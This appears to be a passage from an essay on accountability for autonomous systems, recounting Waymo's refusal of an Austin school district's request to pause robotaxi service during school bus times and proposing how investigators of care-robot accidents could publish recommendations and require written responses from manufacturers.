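Austin's school district had no such power. In November 2025, it asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when children get on and off buses. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the request. It believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January the district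 had documented 23 violations and was asking again.

With hindsight, it looks like Waymo would have done better to pause service during school runs until it had evidence from the road that the repair worked. It would have lost a few hours of business a day in one city. Even at the time, Waymo knew that the repair was new and had little road evidence behind it, and that the people at risk were children.

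Investigators of a care robot accident would have even less power than the NTSB, since social robots have no established investigation body. They can still publish each recommendation with the name of the organisation responsible, ask for a written answer by a fixed date, and publish the answer or report that none came. A manufacturer may have a good reason to refuse, such as a test showing that the proposed distance would make the robot block residents every few days. It should then say what it will do instead and how it will test the alternative. Care homes and insurers could require a satisfactory answer before buying or insuring the robot.
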